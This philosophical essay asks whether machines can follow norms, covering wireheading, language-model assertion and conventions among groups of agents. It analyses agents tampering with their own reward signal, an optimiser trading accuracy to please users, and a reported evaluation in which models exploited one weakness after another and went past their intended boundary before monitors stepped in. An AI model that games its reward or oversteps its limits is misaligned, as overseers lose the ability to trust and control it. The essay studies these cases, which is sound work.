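If an agent can change its own reward signal, its reward need not depend on its success at all. Researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading, after rats that neglected to eat because they could stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), a preprint, distinguishes it from other ways of exploiting a reward. If engineers reward the robot for every mark, it can exploit that poorly chosen measure by marking every pebble, but it is wireheading only if it rewires the device that counts the marks.

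*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes wireheading with two rewards. The inner reward is what the state of the world is worth, and the observed reward is the number the agent receives. A function d turns the inner reward into the observed one. If the sensor works, d leaves the reward unchanged. If the agent has altered the sensor so that it always reports 1, d gives 1 for every inner reward.

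*AIXIjs* (2017) describes a software demonstration in which an agent moves around a grid. One tile lets the agent replace all its future rewards with the largest number the program allows, about 10^16. Going to that tile is "almost by definition" the rational choice for an agent that maximises reward.

The agent need not be sure that the tile exists. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) sets out their argument that a reward-maximiser would use it. The box would give a constant reward of 1, while ordinary behaviour gives an average reward of r, which is below 1. If the agent estimates the probability that the box exists as P, choosing the box is worth at least P, and not choosing it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). If P is 0.9 and r is 0.5, the box is worth at least 0.9 and the alternative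 at most 0.55.

Wittgenstein's diarist could not write "S" incorrectly, because whatever seemed right to him was right. Similarly, once the robot has been to the tile, every mark it makes brings the highest possible reward, so if success just means high reward, the robot can no longer fail.

The robot is still better off than the diarist in one respect, because its world model will still make some false predictions about rocks. It may correctly predict that its roof will leak, but a leak no longer counts as a failure. The delusion box could eliminate its false predictions too. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Ring and Orseau argued that an agent whose only aim was to predict well would also choose the box, because what the box shows is easier to predict than the world. A robot that showed itself the same picture every day would never predict wrongly. They thought that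 a knowledge-seeking agent would not consistently choose the box, presumably because it would soon have nothing left to learn from it.

It is hard to say whether the robot does anything wrong by going to the tile. It has succeeded if its objective was the signal, but if its objective was the dry shelter that the engineers meant the signal to measure, it has failed, though perhaps only by their standard. The novelist who counted reading the newspaper as work had resolved to work, whereas the robot may never have accepted any objective.

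Hutter thought AIXI would probably not "take drugs" in this sense, because doing so would kill it and it would lose its future reward. The prospect of losing future reward would give the robot a reason to keep its battery charged, but not to mark its rocks correctly.

A better remedy is to change what the agent maximises. *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes that an agent should first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model instead of from its observations. The robot would then compare possible futures by how dry its shelter is in each. It would have no reason to seek the tile, since the tile changes the sensor and not the roof. LeCun's cost module also scores represented states of the world. A lone machine of this kind could fail to meet its standard, and rewiring a sensor would not fix the failure. But someone or something must have made dryness the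 standard.

### Who decides what is relevant

Fenoglio argues that the designer sets the standard, however rich the machine's model of the world becomes. His July 2026 preprint discusses LeCun alongside Ben Goertzel, whose OpenCog Hyperon project builds explicit symbolic representations instead of relying on learned predictions. The two disagree about how to build intelligent machines, but both think today's systems need a better inner model of the world. Fenoglio calls this a category mistake. Following Brandom, he holds that representations get their content from a practice of giving and asking for reasons, so adding detail to a model that belongs to no such practice brings it no closer to meaning anything.

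Fenoglio considers the objection, on LeCun's behalf, that a JEPA keeps what is relevant to a task and discards the rest, much as human understanding does, rather than copying the whole world. He replies that in LeCun's design the cost module and the configurator determine what is relevant, and the designer supplies their objectives. An engineer has therefore settled in advance what matters for the machine, whereas people who share a practice can argue about what matters and have to answer for their views. He also points out that LeCun leaves to future work how the configurator should break a complex task into smaller ones.

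The designer settles less than Fenoglio suggests. Suppose she builds in a cost for a wet shelter. The robot can then safely ignore a rock's colour only if colour has nothing to do with keeping out rain, and she may not know whether it does. If the robot ignores layering and its roof leaks, it has ignored the wrong thing, given that objective, and it could discover this alone. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* also notes that every module except the actor and the intrinsic cost is a neural network that learns, so much of the system would come from training.

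Wollowski (2024) summarises LeCun's paper and quotes LeCun's aim of building machines whose behaviour comes from "intrinsic objectives" rather than external rewards. "Intrinsic" here means only that the objective is inside the machine; the machine need not have chosen it. People did not choose to find hunger unpleasant, but they still have their own reasons to eat. It is not obvious that an aim is less one's own because somebody else put it there on purpose.

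The robot's duplicate, which formed by chance, has the same cost module but no designer. Fenoglio would presumably say it has no standard of relevance either, because it shares no practice with anyone. If so, his argument depends on the need for a shared practice, not on the designer, and is only as strong as the case for the social view.

He is more convincing about authority. A geologist sent by her employer to look for iron also has a task somebody else set, but she can ask why the company wants iron, argue that it should look for copper, or resign. The robot can find better ways to keep its shelter dry, but LeCun's description doesn't explain how it could ask whether a dry shelter is worth having.

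### Whether training gives a machine functions

In Millikan's theory, inner states get their functions from a history of selection, and training a machine might provide the right kind of history. Butlin starts from the idea that a history of learning, like natural selection, can subject something to standards of success. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a preprint, says similarly that inner states get the functions they are supposed to perform from selection or learning.

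Suppose engineers trained the robot in a workshop with a good sensor and corrected it whenever it marked a weakly layered rock. Suppose also that one of its inner states came to respond to strong layering, and the training preserved the state for that reason. The state's function would then be to indicate strong layering. When the corroded contact later triggers the state on the plain, the state is false, even though nobody is there to correct the robot.

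*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), another preprint, argues that training differs from natural selection in an important way, because mutations are random, whereas training changes a network's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) in whatever direction reduces the loss. This difference doesn't seem to matter for functions, since on Millikan's theory a trait's function depends on why the trait persisted, not on how it first arose.

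*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, a 2026 preprint, argues that selection can fix a state's content only if some system already uses the state in an organised way, so selection cannot explain how representation began. This objection is less serious for the robot, whose states already guide what it marks and builds.

A machine may be able to acquire functions without engineers. On Nicholas Shea's account, a part can acquire a function by helping its system survive, but learning from feedback can also determine what counts as success, according to the preprint *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), also a preprint, explains that this allows the states of a system with no history to acquire content once the system interacts with its surroundings and learns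 from what succeeds and fails. The chance duplicate would begin with no functions, but it could acquire some by learning which rocks made its roof leak.

A state's function depends on what training favoured. If a state survived only because it helped predict a corroded sensor's readings, its function is to predict those readings, and it performs that function on cold days too.

A state can also keep its function after rewards stop guiding what the robot learns. Once the robot has visited the tile, every mark brings the same reward, so the rewards no longer teach it which marks to make. But the state that responds to layering was trained earlier, and if the robot sets it off for every pebble, the state is false by the standard set by that training. The diarist never had an earlier standard of this kind. Like a biological function, though, the state's function has no authority over the robot.

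### Boundaries and alarms

In a February 2026 preprint, Sarma sets a higher standard, which she argues no system that works entirely by optimisation could meet. She holds that a system has normative standing only if it can treat crossing some boundaries as impermissible, not just disadvantageous, and has a mechanism that stops it when it is about to cross one. Her example is an aircraft in a storm whose instruments contradict each other. The autopilot keeps calculating the best course from bad data, whereas the pilot stops relying on the calculation because it would be wrong to continue.

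Sarma argues that the alarm can't depend on reasoning. Every physical system has limited information, energy and computing power, so it will sometimes malfunction. If it had to detect the malfunction by reasoning, it would be relying on the ability that might be at fault. A second monitor could check the first, but it would need a third to check it. The alarm must therefore interrupt the system directly, as pain makes someone pull her hand off a hot stove. A watchdog timer similarly resets a computer if its software hangs, but Sarma says an agent's alarm would have to be part of the agent, not an external device.

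In her view, optimisation excludes both the boundaries and the alarm. An optimiser puts everything it values on a single scale. If being accurate is worth 100 points, it will say something inaccurate whenever pleasing the user that way is worth 101. It always takes the option with the highest score, so stopping is just another option to be scored. An enormous penalty would not create a boundary, because the system would still weigh the penalty against what it would gain. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026), another preprint, makes the related claim that training by scores turns a norm into a penalty on conduct that someone might notice.

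Sarma's description fits AIXI, which calculates the highest expected reward at every step, and it largely fits LeCun's actor, which looks for the lowest cost. It fits her main target, large language models trained on human ratings, less well. Training changes a network so that it scores better, but when the finished network runs, its weights are normally fixed and it may not be maximising anything. A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and often uses them to pick one at random. Sarma replies that picking at random is not the same as stopping because it would be wrong to go on. That is true, but it does not answer the objection to her premise that maximisation determines everything the system does.

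Her account of human beings suggests why the premise matters. She says that evolution selected people for reproductive success but gave them mechanisms that work without calculating how to reproduce, and that this is how people can stop themselves. Training might likewise select a network for its score and produce a mechanism that doesn't calculate the score, such as a circuit that halts everything when two sensors disagree. The mathematics of training cannot rule this out, and we would need experiments to find out whether it ever happens.

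Optimisers also need not put everything on one scale. A constrained optimiser looks for the highest score only among the options that meet some condition. If the robot must take two readings before each mark, no reward, however large, will make it mark after one. A lexicographic optimiser ranks options by one value and uses a second only to break ties. If accuracy comes first and pleasing people second, it would choose an accuracy of 100 that pleased nobody over an accuracy of 99 that pleased a million people.

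Sarma regards hard constraints as external management and says that a list of forbidden outputs can't anticipate every situation. This is a fair criticism of a filter that blocks some of a chatbot's answers. But a constraint can also be part of how a robot chooses. It would be odd to call that constraint external just because a designer put it there, since Sarma leaves open whether engineers could one day build a machine that meets her standard.

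Sarma objects that a system with a lexicographic ordering must reach a point where it stops improving the first value and turns to the second, which shows that the first was tradeable. A strict ordering has no such point. But exact ties are rare in practice, so designers often treat nearly equal values as tied. A system that does this will give up a little accuracy to please someone, so her objection holds for such systems.

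It is also doubtful whether boundaries and an alarm would be enough. A lift will not move while its doors are open, however many people are waiting, and a switch cuts the motor if somebody forces the doors apart. The lift has a boundary that it doesn't trade off and an alarm that doesn't reason, but it has no obligations. Sarma could reply that the alarm must respond to a norm being violated, not just to a switch. But then she has to explain what makes something a norm *for* the machine, and neither the boundary nor the alarm explains that.

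A solitary machine could meet Sarma's standard, because the standard concerns how a system works, not whom it deals with. Suppose the robot treated its two-reading rule as a fixed boundary, and an alarm stopped it as it was about to mark the dark rock after one reading. If the alarm was of the right kind, the robot would have normative standing in Sarma's sense, even on an empty plain. It would not yet pass the standing test, because stopping itself would not amount to answering to somebody.

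In the symposium paper *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse (2026) lists six abilities someone needs to be answerable for her beliefs. She must be able to guide herself by the norms of a practice, form commitments about how things are, keep them over time, notice when they conflict with one another or with the evidence, revise them when they turn out to be mistaken, and explain herself to others who ask. The robot might manage most of these on its own. It keeps a log, can notice that its cold-day marks conflict with its later readings, and can strike out some of those marks.

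AIXI is further from being answerable, although it is a far better predictor. Rousse distinguishes revising a commitment because it was mistaken from merely changing state in response to new information. When AIXI receives an observation that the 10-bit program did not predict, that program drops out and the others gain weight. AIXI had only given the program a probability of 0.8, so it has no commitment to revise. If a stranger asked it to explain one of its actions, it would answer only if it expected answering to bring more reward.

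## Language models and groups of artificial agents

Robinson Crusoe grew up among people and then lost them. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has almost the opposite history. It learned to produce language before it had interacted with anyone, and only later began exchanging messages with millions of people.

Engineers train a language model in two main stages. They first adjust a network to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of human writing. The collection includes contracts, apologies, arguments and corrections, so the model learns from the record of a social practice, whereas the isolated robot had only rocks to learn from. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's replies and say which they prefer, and the engineers use these ratings to make the preferred kind of reply more likely.

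A language model is not a solitary mind, since people wrote the text it learned from and then corrected its outputs. But it may not belong to their practice either. When a teacher tells a child counting oranges that she skipped one, the child can count again or insist that she didn't. The people who rate a model's outputs never address the model, and it can't dispute their ratings.

Most defenders of the social view require only that a rule-follower has at some point belonged to a group of rule-followers, as Crusoe had before he reached his island. A language model has learned only from such a group's records, which doesn't make it a member. But unlike Crusoe on his island, it now interacts with users, and it might become a member that way.

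### Borrowed words

If a model writes that Paris is the capital of Germany, the sentence is false in English, no matter how high a probability the network assigned it. The model therefore seems to pass the error test more easily than the robot, whose "S" had no use before the robot gave it one.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, think that the meaning of a model's sentence about Paris comes entirely from people. The writers of its training texts had seen Paris or heard about it from others who had. The model learned how these writers put words together, and a human reader interprets what it produces. Floridi et al. compare the model to the raven in Poe's poem, which can repeat "Nevermore" without understanding it.

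Their paper also defines when a model goes wrong. For a question h, P_human(h) is the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. P_AI(h) is the set of claims that a reader would take from the model's output. The model is sound on that question if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that it adds nothing the sources don't support. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it gave a customer details of a refund policy that didn't exist. A support chatbot at Klarna, a payments company, failed it by answering a question about Python programming. The answer was correct, but the company's sources covered only its own services. Whoever chooses the sources therefore sets the standard, and people apply it to the model much as the visiting geologist applied a textbook to the robot's log.

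The model's words may depend less on its readers than this suggests. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the words may refer to things because of the model's place in the linguistic community whose texts it learned from (summarised in Liapis and Panagopoulos, *Technohybridism*, 2026). Most people borrow words in a similar way. Someone who has never been to Peru can make a false claim about Lima, because she got the name from people who got it from others who had been there. Floridi and colleagues would reply that she has at least experienced some things, while the model has experienced nothing. But it isn't obvious why experience of other things should help her refer to Lima.

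Models also influence the language they learned from. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that by the end of that year they had helped to write about 14 per cent of the text of United Nations press releases. If enough people copy a model's way of using a word, that use may become correct. But Liapis and Panagopoulos attribute no authority to the model, and they seem right not to, because a thing can change which uses are correct without having any standing in a dispute about correctness.

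### What feedback teaches

Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that feedback training involves language models in norm-governed practices, so their words have meaning in Wittgenstein's sense, which connects meaning with use. Floridi and colleagues reply that people can use a thing in such a practice without the thing taking part. A chess clock, for example, can show that a player has lost on time, but it isn't playing chess. They say a model doesn't understand a rating as a reason, can't consider whether to accept it, and bears no responsibility for the reply that received it. The rating only leads to a change in the network's numbers.

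This seems right about the training, but it doesn't settle what the trained model can do. A toddler who stops hitting her brother because their father frowns isn't weighing a reason, but years of frowns may help her learn to weigh reasons. To find out whether feedback has had a similar effect on a model, we have to look at how the model behaves after training, such as whether it responds differently to good and bad objections.

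Floridi and colleagues also say that the commitments in Brandom's account presuppose conscious agency. This claim goes beyond Brandom, who explains commitments by how people treat one another. To defend it, Floridi and colleagues need an argument against Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who think a machine without experiences could be a person.

### Who answers for a chatbot

Fenoglio argues that greater capability would not change a language model's position. He calls its exchanges with people "asymmetric communication" because of three conditions that he thinks always hold:

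1. Only the person enforces standards of correctness, and these come from practices that the model doesn't share.
2. Only people are accountable for what follows from an output.
3. An output counts for something only if a person takes it up. If nobody reads it, it has no standing, and if somebody reads and rejects it, it counts only as a rejected suggestion.

In his view, a more fluent model makes these conditions easier to forget, but they remain true.

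The need for uptake applies to people as well as models. If Anna leaves Ben a note offering him a lift, and the note slips behind a radiator before he reads it, she hasn't yet given him a claim to the lift.

The airline's liability for its chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot was answerable for nothing, so the case supports the condition about accountability less than it seems to. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. But the airline would probably also have had to pay if a clerk had invented the policy, and the clerk would still have owed the customer an apology. We need a further reason to treat the chatbot differently from the clerk.

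The condition about correctness is doubtful as a description of what happens, because people often accept a language model's corrections to their grammar or arithmetic. Fenoglio can say that such a correction counts only because the person accepts it. But on the recognition model, Ben's corrections also count partly because Anna has given him the authority to make them. The difference must be that Ben recognises Anna in return, so we have to ask whether a language model could do that.

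Fenoglio thinks that no behaviour could answer this question, because he takes a commitment to be a position in a practice, which no test of ability can detect. He applies this to experiments in which Jack Lindsey (2025) inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's network and found that the concept sometimes appeared in the model's reports about itself. Fenoglio replies that such a report, like a fuel gauge's reading, can be reliable without being a commitment.

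He bases the argument partly on Kripke's claim that no fact about an isolated system settles which rule it follows. But Kripke's sceptic made the same claim about people, and a model in use isn't isolated. At most, Kripke gives us a reason to look at the practice around the model, and we can't know that the model is outside that practice until we look.

Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the relevant kind of position. He rules out only that a machine could gain one on its own, by becoming more capable. This concedes a lot. No institution could make a fuel gauge answerable for its readings, however the law described it, so a machine's abilities must partly determine whether an institution could give it such a position.

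### Ben and the pennies

Suppose Ben, still preparing the school experiment, asks a language model for help. He writes that his 2015 pennies are copper, and a few messages later that he will pull them out of the pile with a magnet. The model writes that he can't rely on both, because a magnet doesn't attract copper. Ben checks the pennies and drops the first claim. The model then writes that pennies from 1995 are solid bronze, so the magnet won't pick them up. Ben tries one and it sticks. The model withdraws its claim and corrects its earlier list, which grouped the 1995 pennies with the bronze ones.

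The model seems to have kept track of Ben's commitments, challenged him, and taken back a claim along with one of its consequences. It may still lack something that normative standing requires, and the things it might lack are of different kinds.

The magnet may not be why the model changed its reply. If the model would have withdrawn the claim just as readily had Ben only written "Are you sure?", it was giving way to him rather than responding to evidence. We could check by running the conversation again without the magnet. A model that passes many tests like this can revise its claims in response to evidence, an ability that a more compliant model lacks.

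It is also unclear who withdrew the claim. Next week Ben opens a new conversation, and the model writes again that the 1995 pennies are bronze. He can't hold it to last week's withdrawal if it keeps no record of that conversation. Meanwhile, other copies may be giving other people the same wrong date. A person who takes back a claim has still taken it back when a new conversation starts. Designers could give a model a lasting record of its commitments, so engineering might solve this problem too.

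Fenoglio would say that even a consistent model with a good memory lacks a position, because nobody treats it as answerable. We can test this by imagining that the replies come from Cara, who works in a call centre, but Ben thinks a machine wrote them and so attributes no commitments to her. She has still told him something false about the 1995 pennies, and she would be right to think she owed him a correction. So whether a reply commits its author can't depend only on how the receiver regards it.

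Fenoglio could answer that Cara belongs to a community that would hold her to what she wrote, even though Ben doesn't. She does, but she could join it only because of her abilities. If a model had the same abilities, excluding it without some other reason would be treating it as the mistress in North Carolina treated Jacobs's grandmother. The comparison holds only if the abilities are the same, and nobody has shown that they are for any existing model. The model therefore lacks both a capacity and a position, and we can't describe the position without saying what its occupant must be able to do.

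### Whether a machine can assert anything

Whether the model *asserted* that the pennies were bronze, or only produced a sentence people would use to assert this, depends on what assertion requires. *Aliens in the Space of Reasons?* (Heinrichs and Knell 2021) begins with a person who says that it will rain this afternoon. She commits herself to giving reasons if a friend asks for them, and she entitles him to use her claim as a premise, for instance in deciding to cancel a barbecue. When an online shop recommends a novel, a customer may also use the recommendation as a premise, but the recommendation system has not committed itself to giving reasons for it.

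Heinrichs and Knell conclude that such systems are sophisticated tools. People say "the thermometer says it's 21.8 degrees", but nobody thinks the thermometer has made a claim. They also discuss a dog that barks when a stranger approaches. Its owner may lock the door because it barks, but she doesn't hold it accountable for a false alarm.

Heinrichs and Knell were writing before ChatGPT appeared, and part of their argument is out of date. They objected that a customer can't discuss a book with a recommendation system as she can with a bookseller, but she can now ask a language model to explain its recommendation and argue with the answer. They also said that machines seem unable to understand themselves as standing in normative relations to anyone. The ability to give reasons on request doesn't show that a machine has this understanding. Heinrichs and Knell say that machines might acquire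 it one day, but admit that they don't know how we could tell.

They also notice a difficulty for the view that responsibility always remains with people. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a diagnosis because a machine produced it, and nobody can check how the machine reached it. If the patient asks for reasons, the doctor is responsible for giving them but has none, and the machine isn't responsible for anything. Fenoglio's condition about accountability can therefore hold even when nobody can do what accountability requires.

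In "AI Assertion", Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set two requirements for assertion. A speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because its outputs have the function of continuing a text, whether the text is a report or a fairy tale. A model further trained to be accurate may meet the first, but Butlin and Viebahn think it still fails the second, though its developers might make assertions through it. The airline's chatbot fits this description, since the tribunal in effect held the airline to what the chatbot had told the customer.

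It is hard to say what would count as sanctioning a model. Users who stop trusting it haven't necessarily sanctioned it, just as people who stop using a well because its water makes them ill haven't sanctioned the well. A sanction seems to require that the agent has something to lose and can connect the loss with what it did wrong. If the isolated robot began to trade its rocks with other robots, and they refused to deal with it after a bad delivery, it would lose the trade and might learn to be more careful. Like memory, this capacity for being sanctioned doesn't look impossible to build into an agent.

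### Brandom on machines that talk

Brandom took a more generous view of talking machines than many of those who use his work. According to Heinrichs and Knell, he thinks the Turing test, in which a machine must converse indistinguishably from a person, is quite appropriate. They suspect this comes from a kind of behaviourism in his theory, because he holds that attitudes can be implicit in acts of sanctioning. They also object that holding a conversation isn't the same as exchanging reasons, since people say things like "Your lecture was fantastic!" out of politeness, with no intention of defending the claim. This is a good objection to a test that consists of small talk, but a tester can also ask for reasons, for example by asking what was wrong with the lecture's second argument.

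Fenoglio takes his account of commitment from Brandom, but he says that no behavioural evidence could show that a machine has undertaken a commitment. If Brandom is right about the Turing test, some behaviour can show this.

In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom doubted that the ability to talk could be built by using an algorithm to combine simpler abilities that don't involve language. When speakers learn something new, they have to revise their beliefs, which requires ignoring almost everything. Jerry Fodor, for example, invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his refrigerator is running. When the refrigerator switches on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, and a sensible person ignores this. But almost any such odd property could matter in some situation, so speakers can't rely on a simple rule to decide which ones to ignore. Creatures without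 language can't even formulate these properties, and Brandom found it hard to see how their abilities could be combined to produce the skill of ignoring the right ones.

Language models give some reason to question this doubt. A trained model runs by doing arithmetic on stored numbers, which doesn't involve language, yet its replies about refrigerators seldom mention the rest of the universe. A critic could respond that the model isn't really talking, but a critic who accepts the Turing test would have to show where the conversation breaks down.

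### A "we" of machines

A machine might also acquire standing from other machines. Lo Presti argues that machines could become thinkers in the full sense, or "sapient", only in this way. He discusses Dolores, an android in the television series *Westworld*, who rejects the part her makers wrote for her and starts an uprising. In his view, even the ability to choose her own goals would not make her sapient. She and others would have to recognise certain standards as binding them together, so that they could have thoughts of the form "We shall do this in these circumstances".

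Lo Presti concludes that people can't impose such a community on machines, because the machines would then be following our standards rather than ones they had established together. People can't grant it either. An owner who regards her cats as sapient does not make them so, and machines that recognised one another would not need our agreement. We could build machines capable of forming a community, but they would have to form it themselves.

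The claim about granting seems right, but the claim about imposing is too strong. Adults apply their standards to a child long before she can agree to them, and she later makes them her own, partly by arguing about them. If machines learned our standards in training and then began to criticise and revise them, it would be odd to say that the standards could not be theirs just because we supplied the first version.

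It is also unclear why the community should contain only machines. Lo Presti says that pets do not form a community among themselves or with their owners, which allows for a community of people and machines. A machine that belonged only to a community of machines might have standing among its fellow members but no claim against anyone else. Similarly, other enslaved people recognised Jacobs's grandmother, but their recognition could not give her a claim against her mistress.

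In *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, Roden raises a more basic problem. Brandom says that a ticket-taker at a door entitles people with tickets to enter, just by responding to them differently. Roden objects, as Hattiangadi did about punishment, that the behaviour fits many entitlements. When the ticket-taker opens the door, he may be following a rule to admit anyone with a ticket, or a rule to admit only ticket holders born within five miles, or he may be breaking a rule against admitting anyone. If we say he has a particular rule in mind, we have assumed the kind of thought Brandom set out to explain.

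An automatic barrier at a railway station distinguishes people with tickets from people without them at least as reliably as a person does, but nobody thinks it has recognised a passenger's right to travel. So a group of machines could respond to one another in regular ways without having any norms.

Roden considers Joseph Heath's proposal that norms come from expectations. One individual expects the other to punish certain behaviour, the other is disposed to punish it, and over time they settle on a common pattern. Roden replies that an expectation already has content. Without that content, the pair would be like two pendulum clocks on the same shelf, which can synchronise without expecting anything of each other. His objection has the same weakness as Hattiangadi's, because if some rules are more natural than others, the ticket-taker's behaviour doesn't fit all of them equally well. The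 objection does show that we can't infer a norm from a pattern of sanctions alone.

Roden concludes that we have no reason to expect future agents to belong to communities or take part in discourse. He imagines an agent that can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of itself, and argues that attributing beliefs and desires to it would not help anyone predict what it would do. Such an agent may be possible, but if nobody could interpret it, nobody could understand a promise it made, so it would have no normative standing.

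### Twenty-four agents and ten names

Experimenters have begun to study what groups of language models do when nobody directs them. In "Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations" (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported on a game played by groups of agents, typically 24, all running on the same model. A program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten. Both gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its last few meetings, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group.

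Each group nevertheless settled on a single name. Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents with no record of past meetings showed no preference between them. The experimenters then added agents that always chose a different name. When there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched to that name, though the number needed varied greatly between models.

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) describes a convention as a regularity, such as driving on the left, that people keep to because they expect others to. The names the groups used come close to being conventions. But Gilbert's account of a social rule, which Kusch endorses, also requires members to criticise those who depart from it and to believe that they have a claim on one another. The game gave the agents no way to criticise one another. When an agent chose the wrong name, its partner lost points and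 could only take this into account next time. A minority that refused to go along with the others, and so changed the name its group used, hadn't broken a rule.

Fenoglio gives a different reason for denying that these agents had norms. He says the patterns count as norms only if people take them up at some later stage of oversight. This seems mistaken. If a group of agents did criticise one another and answer the criticism, a scientist who read the log would discover their norms rather than create them, as an anthropologist discovers a village's. Fenoglio would do better to argue that the agents weren't criticising anyone.

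Fenoglio also holds that an exchange between machines has no communicative standing if no person ever reads it or acts on it. In an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026, models in an evaluation pursued a narrow objective and reached it in a way nobody had foreseen, by exploiting one weakness after another. They went beyond their intended boundary before the people monitoring them stepped in. Fenoglio calls this "unsupervised execution, not autonomy", because people had set the objective and had to answer for the breach.

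He seems right that acting without supervision isn't enough for autonomy. Cooperating without supervision wouldn't by itself make a group of agents a community in Lo Presti's sense either, since ants do that. A more revealing test would be whether the other agents would complain if one offered to share a file and then didn't, and whether that agent would treat the complaints as a reason to explain itself.

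### Learning to punish

Agents in an earlier experiment did punish one another. In "Spurious Normativity Enhances Learning of Compliance and Enforcement Behavior in Artificial Agents" (2022), Raphael Köster and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to gather berries in a simulated world. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the harm was delayed, so the agents had trouble learning its cause.

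The experimenters compared three versions of this world. The first had no taboos. In the second, eating the poisonous berry left a visible mark on the eater, and other agents earned a reward for punishing marked agents, which lost points when punished. The third added a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents learned to avoid the poison better when eating it was taboo, and the second taboo improved their overall results further because it gave them more practice at punishing. They learned to enforce the taboos before they learned to comply with them.

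This is an interesting result about how a group can develop stable patterns of enforcement, but the agents weren't holding one another responsible. The experimenters chose what was taboo and rewarded agents for punishing it. The agents also responded to the mark rather than the eating, without knowing what the mark meant. In terms of Darwall's example of someone standing on your foot, they could push the offender off but had no way to demand that it move.

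In a successor to this experiment, Eugene Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2023) built agents that could observe every punishment in their group. Each agent learned from these to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and it had a built-in motive to punish as the group did. Shared patterns of punishment emerged that the experimenters had not chosen. These agents were closer than the earlier ones to having a norm of their own, since what each treated as an offence depended on how the others responded, but a punished agent still could not contest its punishment.

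Being able to contest a punishment matters because people who hold one another responsible also accept excuses, and someone blamed for an accident can object. None of the agents in these experiments could explain that it had eaten the berry by accident, or complain that the agent punishing it had eaten one too.

Groups of language models could exchange excuses, because their training texts are full of them. Suppose several agents trade goods for a year and keep records of what each has agreed to deliver. One fails to deliver, and the others ask why. They would accept a flooded warehouse as an excuse, but not a better price elsewhere. The accused agent replies that one of its accusers did the same in March, and that accuser checks the records and drops the complaint.

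Children learn to accuse and excuse by imitation, so to judge the objection that such agents would only be imitating people, we need a way to distinguish copying a practice from taking part in it. An actor who plays a creditor demands his money at every performance, whether or not anyone in the cast owes him any. An agent would not be much like the actor if it demanded payment only when another agent had failed to pay, dropped the demand when it received a good excuse, and paid its own debts even when it could have got away with not paying.
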